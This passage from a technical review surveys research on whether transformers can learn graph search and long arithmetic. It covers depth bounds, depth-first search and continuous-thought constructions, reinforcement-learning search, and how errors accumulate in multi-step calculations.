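The number of loops used in training may determine how far a looped transformer advances per loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to combine a sequence of permutations and give the running result at every position. Models with one loop per position learned to solve one position per loop, and models with half as many loops solved two. The models advanced only about as fast as their training required, by a roughly constant amount per loop, though they could have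 doubled their reach with each loop, as in path merging.

### The failure on larger graphs

When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on larger and larger graphs, with 14 random seeds for each size, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero. This happened even though path merging should handle larger graphs easily, because each extra layer doubles the distance it can search.

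Making the models larger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a first plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Decoder-only models with a more modern way of encoding positions had the same difficulty.

Each model in these experiments was trained on 236 million examples, while the six-layer model in the main experiment was trained on 883 million. Some of the models that failed might have succeeded with more training.

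In other experiments, the model worked in written steps. In one version, the prompt contains the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search has visited so far, and the model names the next node to visit. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, a clear improvement, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total was no lower.

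Another version splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names that neighbour. This version also became harder on larger graphs, and larger models did no better.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces and apply it to new graphs. Their proof assumes carefully chosen training data and an idealised form of training, so it doesn't show that a transformer would learn the algorithm through ordinary training with reasonable resources. The result is therefore compatible with what Saparov and colleagues found.

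### Architecture, data or size

The architecture doesn't seem to rule out search on these larger graphs. An eight-layer model could cover 128 steps by path merging, so the proven lower bounds on the number of layers don't explain the failure. Models with the same design and kind of data also succeeded or failed depending on their random initial weights. This suggests that the network can implement the algorithm but training has trouble finding it.

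A different mix or order of training data might make it easier to find. The balanced distribution gives every lookahead equal weight, so easy examples become rarer as the graphs grow. One example in 20 has a lookahead of 1 when lookaheads go up to 20, but one in 40 does when they go up to 40. Saparov and colleagues suggest a curriculum that starts with easy problems but didn't test one. Zhang and colleagues found that a curriculum can remove a barrier of this kind. Their models failed to learn one set of 120 permutations until the researchers taught them to combine two permutations before giving them sequences.

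The written searches also became harder on larger graphs, even though the next node in a depth-first search depends only on the edges and the nodes already visited, so the model doesn't need to look ahead. A shortage of easy lookaheads therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may struggle to find the right edges in a long, shuffled list, which Frydenlund identified as the main obstacle in the path-star task. The node labels in all these experiments are arbitrary, and meaningful names might make the edges easier to match. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

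Roy and Saparov (2025) show in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* that larger graphs can be easier to learn. Each of their models memorised one graph from examples of connected and unconnected node pairs, then judged whether new pairs were connected. When the graph consisted of ten separate chains, accuracy rose from about 60% with 50 nodes in total to about 80% with 100 and close to 100% with 200 or more. Wider models did no better on the 100-node version. Adding nodes to a fixed graph provides more training examples about the same chains, whereas adding them when every prompt contains a new graph only makes each example longer.

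It is harder to say whether the models were too small. Saparov and colleagues conclude in their abstract that increasing scale will not lead to robust search, but later say that much larger models might acquire the ability. The second statement fits their evidence better. On the original task, they compared model sizes only on graphs of up to 31 nodes, which small models can already learn to search. Extra parameters didn't reliably speed up learning at that size, but the comparison doesn't show whether a large model could learn to search graphs that a small one can't. Their comparisons with written steps used only slightly larger graphs, of up to 35 or 45 nodes. All of their models were also far smaller than the pretrained language models that Rameshkumar and colleagues test at lookaheads of several hundred.

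## How many layers and steps graph search requires

Training experiments show what a particular network learned, while theorists prove what a given design could compute with the best possible weights. Many theorists use graph reachability as the test because computer scientists already know a good deal about how hard it is for other kinds of machine. A transformer can do the necessary computation by using more layers, writing out steps, or taking continuous steps, which feed an internal vector back into the network in place of a word.

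*Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) distinguishes a design's capacity, which is what it could compute, from its learnability, which is what it can learn from a fairly small number of examples. The eight-layer models in the last section had the capacity for path merging on larger graphs, but training rarely found the right weights.

### Retrieval, parallelisable and search tasks

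*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph tasks by the size of transformer that can solve them. In the table, $N$ is the number of nodes plus edges, and the width is the length of the list of numbers at each token position.

| Class | Examples | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Count the nodes, check whether an edge exists, count a node's edges | 1 | Proportional to $\log N$ |
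| Parallelisable | Decide whether two nodes of an undirected graph are connected, find a cycle | Proportional to $\log N$ | A small power of $N$ |
| Search | Find a shortest path, decide reachability in a directed graph | Proportional to $\log N$ | Slightly more than $\sqrt{N}$ |

One layer is enough for retrieval because a single round of attention can look up an edge or add up a total. For connectivity and shortest paths, a one-layer transformer would need a width that grows almost in proportion to $N$. Within each of the two harder classes, parallelisable tasks and search tasks, a fast parallel method for one task gives a nearly as fast method for the others. Some parallelisable tasks, such as finding a cycle, also need either blank padding tokens in the prompt or the greater width that search tasks use.

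These proofs use an idealised transformer in which each position can apply any function to its own numbers between rounds of attention, and only communication between positions is limited. This strengthens the lower bounds, because they hold even with unlimited local computation. It also makes the constructions less convincing, because a real transformer has only a small network at each position, which may not be able to compute the function a proof requires.

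The researchers also trained transformers with 60 million parameters on these tasks, and the theoretical ranking did not predict which were easy to learn. With 1,000 training examples, the transformers scored 92.9% on connectivity but only 31.6% on counting a node's edges, which is in the ranking's easiest class. Guessing does better on connectivity because it is a yes-or-no question. With 100,000 examples, accuracy on edge counting rose to 91.7%. A graph neural network, which passes messages only along the graph's edges, reached 99.4% on edge counting with 1,000 examples. Its design favours solutions that use only a node's neighbours.

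Sanford and colleagues see their shortest-path results as evidence that search tasks need very large models. With 1,000 examples, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters scored 92.8%, while the small transformer scored 57.4%. But the small transformer scored 97.1% with 100,000 examples, so on these graphs more data made up for its small size.

### Connectivity by doubling

The argument that logarithmic depth is enough rests on doubling, as path merging does. Suppose that $B_\ell(i,j)$ is true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from node $i$ to node $j$. Any path up to twice as long has a midpoint $k$, so

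$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\ B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

In the five-edge graph, $B_0(5,3)$ and $B_0(3,6)$ are true because those edges exist, so $B_1(5,6)$ is true because node 5 can reach node 6 through node 3. A path that repeats no node has fewer than $n$ edges in a graph of $n$ nodes, so about $\log_2 n$ doublings are enough to determine whether any node can reach any other.

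Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn this into a transformer that handles directed graphs. One position for every pair of nodes stores $B$, and one for every triple $(i,k,j)$ tests a possible midpoint. Each doubling takes two layers, one to test the triples and one to collect the results for each pair. Setting up the positions and reading off the answer takes another 18, for a total of

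$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

A model with 32 layers could therefore handle 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit practically unbounded, but the triples need $n^3$ padding tokens, which is about 2 million for 128 nodes and roughly $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Prompt length would therefore limit the size of the graph well before the number of layers did. The 18 extra layers are specific to this construction. Path merging and the matrix method of Ye and colleagues both start reaching more distant nodes within the first few layers.

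Sanford and colleagues left open whether padding could replace the greater width their search tasks need. This construction suggests it can, because it solves directed reachability with a fixed width. However, it starts from a full adjacency matrix instead of a list of edges.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) had earlier shown that a transformer of logarithmic depth can solve graph connectivity, and that graph neural networks must be much deeper or wider to match it. In a graph neural network, information has to cross every edge between one end of a chain and the other. Attention can link any two positions directly, so a transformer can skip over stretches it has already joined.

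Numerical precision sets another limit. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* constructs a looped network that can run breadth-first search, depth-first search and several other algorithms on larger graphs without more parameters. The network needs extra attention heads connected to the graph, and with finite precision it fails on graphs beyond a certain size.

### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

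Merrill and Sabharwal give one reason to think that the number of layers must grow with the input length $n$. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe that directed reachability lies outside it. Extra width doesn't help unless it grows faster than every power of $n$, and writing out a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ doesn't help either. The argument doesn't show how quickly the number of layers must grow.

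For a more precise bound, Sanford and colleagues compare a transformer with a large group of computers that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds. One layer is roughly equivalent to one round, so results about rounds carry over to layers. The computers can solve connectivity in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, and they can't do better if the one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture is true.

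In the problem behind the conjecture, the computers must determine whether a graph is one cycle of $n$ nodes or two separate cycles of $n/2$ nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so looking near a node doesn't distinguish them. The computers can join short stretches in pairs until they get around a whole cycle, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. If no faster method exists, a transformer whose width is small relative to the graph needs logarithmic depth for at least the hardest graphs in every parallelisable task.

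Nobody has proved the conjecture, and *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains why a proof would be hard to find. If any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time needs a growing number of rounds, then circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve that problem. A proof of the conjecture would therefore settle a major open question by separating the classes P and NC¹.

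Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained transformers follow the predicted relation between depth and length, using running products of permutations, like those in the last section, instead of graphs. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model at each depth was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their construction uses. The models therefore learned to use depth almost as efficiently as the construction does on this task, but the experiment doesn't show that they would on graphs.

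### A depth-first search in two layers

A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. Ma and Sojoudi asked how small a transformer can be and still write out a complete depth-first search, including dead ends and backtracking. They measured size as the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of precision, which they call representation size. This is the amount of information one layer can deliver to a single position.

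A one-layer model needs a large representation even to follow a single edge. Suppose exactly one edge leaves the current node and the model has to name the node at its other end. The prompt lists each edge as a source token followed by a target token. In the first layer, the position that holds the 3 of the edge 5→3 has no information about the 5 before it, so its contribution to the final sum is the same for every possible source. The sum therefore has to carry about one bit for every edge to give the right answer whichever edge starts at the current node. A dense graph with $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^2$ edges, so the representation size must also be on the order of $N^2$.

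With two layers, the search takes only about $N \log N$ steps. The first layer copies the preceding token into each position. In the edge 5→3, for example, the position of the 3 then holds the whole edge. Likewise, each node's position in the search written so far holds the move that led to that node. The second layer then chooses the next node with two attention heads.

The forward head adds points to the nodes that the current node's edges lead to. It also subtracts points from every node already in the written search, so only unvisited nodes keep a positive score. The backtracking head adds points to a node when the search moved from it to the current node, and subtracts points when the search moved the other way. These points cancel out for a child that the search has visited and returned from, which leaves only the node from which the search first reached the current one. The forward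 head's points are worth more, so the model backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children.

The table shows a search for node 6 that starts at node 5 in the five-edge graph. A forward move scores 2 points and a move back scores 1.

| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points each for 4 and 3 | none | 4 (or 3) |
| 5, 4 | 2 points for 1 | 1 point for 5 | 1 |
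| 5, 4, 1 | none | 1 point for 4 | 4 |
| 5, 4, 1, 4 | none | 1 point for 5 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 4, 5 | 2 points for 3 | none | 3 |
| 5, 4, 1, 4, 5, 3 | 2 points for 6 | 1 point for 5 | 6 |

The search takes six written steps, or two if the model tries node 3 first. In general, a depth-first search enters and backs out of each node other than the start at most once, so it needs at most $2(N-1)$ steps.

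The second layer reduces the information each layer must deliver from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$, but it doesn't reduce running time or the number of parameters. With one layer or two, the weight matrices have about $N^2$ entries, and a dense graph takes about $N^2$ tokens to describe. The construction also gives every node its own coordinate in the model's vectors, so the width grows with the graph, whereas a real language model has a fixed width. Some growth is unavoidable because an exact search must distinguish $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes. The second layer uses a simplified form of attention in which the weights don't have to add up to 1.

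More layers let the model look further ahead before each move. The lookahead of $1 + 2^{k-3}$ from the last section is 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three to six layers. The first layer prepares the edges, and the second records which nodes lie within one step of each edge's two ends. Each later layer doubles the range, except the last, which chooses the next node. If an unvisited child can reach the goal within the remaining range, the model moves there. Otherwise it continues the depth-first search. On the five-edge graph, three layers are enough to determine from node 5 that node 3 leads to the goal and node 4 doesn't, so the model writes 3 and then 6.

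This doesn't guarantee a much shorter search on every graph. Until the goal comes within range, the model may still explore one dead end after another. The check also shows only that a child can reach the goal within range, not which child is closest.

### Training the two heads

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find this search when only part of the network is trained. They fix the first layer in advance, along with the parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes, and train only how the two heads match nodes to one another. All the training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several dead ends, and differ only in their node labels. The written searches visit each dead end and come back.

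Under these conditions, the error on every directed graph with the same number of nodes eventually falls towards zero, although the model was trained on graphs of only one shape. The forward signal grows about twice as fast as the backtracking signal, so the model comes to prefer unvisited nodes. If the starting weights are all equal, the backtracking head may never become active, so the researchers start with a slight preference for matching each node with itself.

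The result was checked on 64,325 situations from searches through 300 random graphs of 16 nodes. The model chose correctly in most of these situations early in training. The exceptions occurred at nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from, where both heads add points to the same place. The model took about 500 times as long to learn these cases.

The researchers also checked their proofs by computer. But ordinary training text seldom includes complete searches that write out every dead end. The researchers say that trained large models seem to search approximately, using heuristics, whereas the search they constructed is exact.

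### Continuous thoughts

When a model writes a step, it has to pick one token. At node 5 its output may give nodes 4 and 3 equally high probability, but the text can only continue with one of them. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which avoids this choice by using the output vector itself as the next input, rather than picking a token and feeding its embedding back in. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a special token switches the model to answering in words.

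The method still uses written reasoning in training. In stage $i$, the model produces $i$ continuous thoughts and then has to predict the $i$-th step of a written solution. The thoughts themselves have no direct training target.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that with this method a two-layer transformer can solve directed reachability. The prompt lists the edges, a start node and two candidate goals, exactly one of which is reachable. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$, then the thought after $c$ steps is

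$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

One thought vector thus holds all the nodes reached so far, with equal weight. Zhu and colleagues call this a superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics. Because the node embeddings are at right angles to one another, the model can check whether a node has been reached by taking the dot product of that node's embedding with the thought vector.

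As in the depth-first construction, the first layer copies each edge's two ends into one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it contains and adds the targets of those edges to itself. A filter then removes small weights on other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal again.

Suppose the question is whether node 6 or node 2 can be reached from node 5 in the five-edge graph.

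| Continuous thoughts | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 6 | 0.45 |

After two thoughts, node 6 has a weight of 0.45 and node 2 has none, so the model answers 6 without ever having to choose between nodes 4 and 3. This is a breadth-first search in which each thought advances along all branches at once, so the model needs at most $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter.

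The advantage over written steps depends on how much the graph branches. The next table compares the three constructions on a complete binary tree with 15 nodes, where the goal is one of the eight leaves, three steps from the root.

| Construction | Layers | Steps | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, depth alone | 26 | none | 3,375 padding tokens |
| Ma and Sojoudi, written search | 2 | 3 to 25, on average 14 | width grows with the number of nodes |
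| Zhu and colleagues, continuous thoughts | 2 | 3 | width grows with the number of nodes |

The written search takes 25 steps if it tries the correct leaf last, but on a single chain it takes the same number of steps as the continuous thoughts.

Zhu and colleagues report a larger gap. Their continuous search takes $D$ steps, while the best result then known for written search took about $n^2$ steps on a graph of $n$ nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's later construction needs at most $2(n-1)$ written steps, which reduces the gap to $D$ versus about $2n$. Nobody has proved that written search needs as many as $2n$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies only that, under the usual assumptions, a model with a fixed number of layers needs more than a multiple of $\log n$ written steps.

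A written search also contains the route to the goal, while the final thought shows only that the goal is reachable. Since the embeddings must be at right angles to each other, the vector needs at least one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, including every node, which makes it less surprising that one vector can store so many nodes.

### What the trained vectors contain

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on questions that took three or four hops, where guessing would get 50% right. With continuous thoughts, it answered almost all of them correctly. The same network got about 75% right whether it was trained to write its steps or to answer immediately. A 12-layer network that wrote its steps got 83%.

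The networks that wrote their steps learned from correct routes, without dead ends or backtracking, so they had to pick the right branch the first time. The experiment therefore does not compare continuous search with written search. A two-layer model trained on complete depth-first searches would be a fairer comparison.

To see whether the trained network had learned the construction, the researchers measured how much attention each thought placed on different kinds of edges. The groups in the table overlap because the edges on the correct route are a subset of those leaving the newest nodes, which are a subset of those leaving reached nodes.

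| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Leaving any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Leaving the newest nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, the trained network's attention pattern is close to the construction's. By the fourth, edges on the correct route receive almost eight times as much attention as the average edge from a reached node. The network evidently tracks several branches but ranks them, whereas the construction weights them equally. Ranking could be more useful in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

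The model might favour the correct route because it was trained on correct routes. To test this, the researchers trained another model to predict a random node at the right distance from the start instead. It was just as accurate and its thoughts favoured similar nodes, but the researchers don't have an explanation for this. All these measurements are correlational. A more direct test of the mechanism would be to remove one node from a thought and check whether the nodes beyond it disappear from the next thought.

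### Why training keeps several branches open

Surprisingly, a model trained on one correct route per graph learns to represent the other routes too. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a single number $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought responds to edges that leave the nodes it contains. If $\mu$ is zero, the graph has no effect on the thought. If $\mu$ is very large, the thought puts almost all its weight on the new nodes with the most incoming edges.

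Suppose the thought contains nodes A and B, and the graph has the edges A→C, B→C and A→D. Node C receives a contribution of $2\mu$ and node D only $\mu$. If the correct route goes through D, raising $\mu$ helps at first, because it separates C and D from the nodes that can't be reached yet. Beyond some point, raising $\mu$ further mostly favours C and makes D less likely. Training therefore stops raising $\mu$ at a moderate value, where C and D both keep substantial weight.

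Zhu and colleagues prove that $\mu$ stays bounded whenever the correct next node has fewer incoming edges from the reached nodes than some other node, and grows without limit if the correct node has the most. $\mu$ also grows without limit if training rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, because such training doesn't penalise favouring C over D.

The proof leaves out much of the network. It takes the first layer's copying as given, removes the filter after attention, and uses the symmetry between node labels to reduce the second layer's attention weights to this one number. For each stage of training, it also assumes that the earlier thoughts already hold the right nodes.

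In a full two-layer network, the researchers tracked how much more strongly the model responded to edges from the newest nodes than to other edges. The difference rose during the first stage and levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted. The model learned the second thought much faster. The same pattern then appeared in the third and fourth thoughts, although the model had not yet been trained to produce more than two. The model's final accuracy was 96.2%. The theory's account of the final answer fitted less well, because it predicts that two other signals grow forever, but they levelled off in the experiment.

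### Learning to search from reward alone

These training results all rely on worked routes or searches, but *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that sees no examples and is rewarded only when it finds the goal. The graph is a tree in which every node has either $k$ children or none, and the model can't see it in advance. At each step the model is told only which node it has reached and whether that node is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can then move to the parent or to one of the children. The knowledge-graph systems that fetch edges one node at a time work similarly, but here the edges have no labels to suggest which way to go.

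The researchers first construct a shallow transformer with two heads that performs a random depth-first search. One head looks up which children the model has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for moving up to the parent when the model is at a wrong leaf, and lowers it at an internal node. Once the model has tried all the children of an internal node, their scores are so low that moving up has the highest score. The network doesn't need a separate layer for copying, because its input already stores each move together with the nodes before and after it.

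Training begins on trees of depth 1, which have a root and $k$ leaves. The model learns to return from a wrong leaf and try another, and it becomes almost perfect. But on deeper trees of depth $l$, its success rate is only on the order of

$$\frac{1}{k^{\,l-1}}$$

With three children per node and a depth of 4, that is about 1 in 27. The model has learned to search the leaves below a node, but it can't leave that node once it has tried them all. Trees of depth 1 never require this, because their only internal node is the root. Training on trees of depth 2 teaches the model to do this, and it then succeeds on deeper trees too, up to a maximum depth $L$ set in advance.

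This guarantee's bound on the training time at depth 2 grows in proportion to $k^L$, so each additional level of the tree multiplies it by $k$. In simulations on trees with three children per node and up to four levels, the researchers used 1,000 training updates for the first stage and 49,600 for the second.

The result also depends heavily on the rules of the task. An attempt fails if the model repeats an action at the same node. Once the model has gone up from a node, it can never go back down to it, so leaving any part of a branch unexplored may put the goal out of reach. Depth-first search is therefore the only strategy that always succeeds, and the proof shows that training finds it. The proof doesn't show that a model would learn depth-first search if the rules allowed it to repeat actions, or that it could handle graphs with cycles.

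If the goal is equally likely to lie under any child, the order in which the model tries the children doesn't affect the average length of the search. Yang and colleagues prove that when some children are more likely than others and the reward shrinks with every step, the best strategy is a depth-first search that tries the children from most to least likely. They also prove that the two heads can carry out this search, but their only evidence that training finds it is that the model learned it in their simulations.

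## Arithmetic and logic puzzles as computation graphs

Multiplying 62 by 79 requires no search because the usual written method prescribes every step. The only difficulty is carrying them all out correctly. The steps form a computation graph, in which each intermediate result depends on earlier ones.

### The graph of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses such graphs to measure how complex a task is. Here is a slightly simplified version of its graph for 62 × 79. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input.

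| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | the digits 6, 2, 7 and 9 |
| 1 | 9×2 = 18, 9×6 = 54, 7×2 = 14, 7×6 = 42 |
| 2 | digit 8 and carry 1 (from 18), digit 4 and carry 1 (from 14) |
| 3 | 54+1 = 55, 42+1 = 43 |
| 4 | 558, 434 |
| 5 | 558+4340 = 4898 |

The graph's depth is its highest layer number, 5, and its size is 17 nodes. Dividing size by depth gives an average parallelism of 3.4. Dziri and colleagues define width as the most common value among the nodes' shortest distances from an input. Here the width is 2, because six nodes lie at that distance. They intend width to show how many values a solver must keep track of at once, but the node count, six, seems more useful for that than the distance, 2.

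The graph grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Two-digit numbers need four one-digit multiplications, and five-digit numbers need 25.

A computation graph describes one method of solving a problem, and the same problem can have several graphs. Someone who works out 62 × 80 and subtracts 62 follows a much smaller graph than the one above. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which graph a model followed, if any.

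### Three tasks in 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication and two other tasks, including a logic-grid puzzle in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where, with which car and which favourite sport. The nodes of the puzzle's graph are partly filled tables, and each step fills in at least one cell using as few clues as possible. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) measures the size of such puzzles by the number of possible solutions, which is $(N!)^M$ for $N$ houses and $M$ attributes. Three houses with three attributes have 216 possible solutions, and six with six have about $10^{17}$.

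The third task was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are neighbours. Dynamic programming solves it by working backward. If $a_i$ is the number at position $i$, the best total from there onwards is

$$d_i = \max(d_{i+1},\ a_i + d_{i+2},\ 0)$$

For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and the solution is to choose 3 and 5.

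GPT-4 answered 59% of three-digit multiplications correctly, and on all three tasks accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, using about 1.8 million problems for multiplication. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did badly on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps gave the same result. They also kept training long after accuracy levelled off, spending $50,000 on one run, but saw no grokking.

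### Partly right answers

Even when the models got a product wrong, they often got some of its digits right. The product's last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it without multiplying the rest. The first digits of the two numbers also largely determine the product's first digit. The product's middle digits depend on much more of the graph.

*Close enough?* (2026) reports another partial success in small models. In one set of three-digit multiplications, 91% of the wrong hundreds digits still matched the correct digit in being odd or even, compared with about 45% expected if the wrong digits were picked at random.

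Dziri and colleagues suggest that models also get whole answers right by matching parts of the graph to calculations they saw in training. To test this, they counted how often each node in a model's written work, together with everything it depended on, appeared in the training data. For example, the calculation that leads to 558 also appears in 62 × 39. In multiplication and dynamic programming, these counts were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

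This is weak evidence for matching, because a model that had learned the method imperfectly would also do better on the steps it had practised most. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, because its formal definition uses the steps the model wrote. Training examples contain no mistakes, so a wrong step can't match any of them, which automatically lowers the count for wrong answers.

Another result is better evidence that the models didn't always rely on their written steps. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not included in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one error.

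### Local and inherited errors

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes an attempt at 62 × 79 by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error, because the step was wrong even though its inputs were right. If a model instead writes 9 × 2 = 16 and does everything else correctly, the partial product becomes 556 and the answer 4896. These later values have propagation errors, caused by the earlier mistake.

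In the models' written work, propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models can perform single steps but fail to combine them. But a person who understood the method and made one early mistake would produce the same pattern, because every value that depends on the mistake would also be wrong.

### Do errors accumulate?

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, all of which must be correct, and each goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then

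$$(1-e)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. Dziri and colleagues therefore argue that language models will fail at long calculations even if they are good at each step.

They also prove a version in which a model can recover from an error. If $s_n$ is the probability that the value after $n$ steps is correct, and $c$ is the highest probability that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step, then

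$$s_n \le (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

For long calculations, this upper bound approaches $c/(c+e)$. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens only by chance, so $c$ is much smaller than $e$ and the bound is close to zero. A model that checks its work can do better. With an error rate of 1% and a 9% chance of recovery at each step, the bound stays near 90% even for very long calculations.

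Some models don't recover from errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, the shortest solution takes 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23, followed it with 40 more invalid moves and then output a statement that it had finished. Models trained to reason at length revisit earlier steps much more often, so the assumption of no recovery is less plausible for them.

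The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication, dynamic programming and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula $(1-e)^n$ fitted the results badly. They propose that a model attends slightly too much to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up until they cross a threshold and change the output. The errors are correlated because the same slightly inaccurate weights process every digit.

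Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions $q$ in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When $q = 2$, the accuracy at length $n$ is

$$1 - e^{-1/(r n^2)}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. The table compares this with independent errors at a rate of 1%, using the $r$ for which the two formulas agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
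|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Under the second formula, a model is almost perfect up to a certain length and then quickly gets worse, even though its method stays the same.

The formula fitted most of the results well, but that only weakly supports the proposed mechanism, since many processes could produce a similar curve. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted again when the researchers told the model exactly which procedure to use, so without that instruction the model may have used different methods for different lengths.

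They also tried a prompt that had the model turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that 62 becomes $6x + 2$ and each digit's place is labeled. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. At least some of the errors therefore came from how the model carried out the task rather than from a fixed limit on what it could compute.

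### Word problems with known graphs

In multiplication, every step of the method is necessary, but word problems often include irrelevant information, so a solver has to decide which parts of the graph to compute. Allen-Zhu and three co-authors studied this in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems generated from random dependency graphs.

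One problem asks how many backpacks Central High has. It gives six facts in random order, such as that each dance studio has 17 school daypacks. Two of the facts are about another school and don't matter. The solution computes that Central High has 7 film studios with 22 backpacks each, and multiplies the two numbers to get 16. (All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, which keeps the numbers small. The product of 7 and 22 is 154, which leaves a remainder of 16.)

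The model solved about 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. Models trained on problems with up to 15 operations were tested on problems with up to 23, and those trained on up to 21 were tested on up to 32. Accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest of these. No test problem had the same solution template as a training problem, so the model couldn't have memorised whole solutions.

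The model also almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. To do this, it needs information about which quantities the answer depends on before it writes the first step. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, predicted from the activity at the end of the question whether a given quantity was necessary. They were 95% to almost 100% accurate on the standard medium-difficulty problems. They did much worse on a model with random weights, so most of this information must have come from training.

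Probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The model's mistakes are some evidence that it does. When the researchers replaced the original question with one about another quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. In most of these cases, the probes had already wrongly classified the extra quantity as necessary. So the mistake seems to have been in the plan, before the model wrote anything.

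Next-token training failed on the path-star task but taught this model to plan. The word problems varied in length and many were short, which may have let the model learn planning gradually. Depth also mattered, since a 16-layer network solved longer problems than a wider 4-layer network of twice the size, even though both wrote out their steps.

These results are evidence against the view that transformers can only match calculations they have seen. They don't show that GPT-3 could have learned long multiplication in the same way, because the researchers deliberately made the arithmetic easy and trained the model on a huge variety of graphs.

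### The dispute over puzzle collapse

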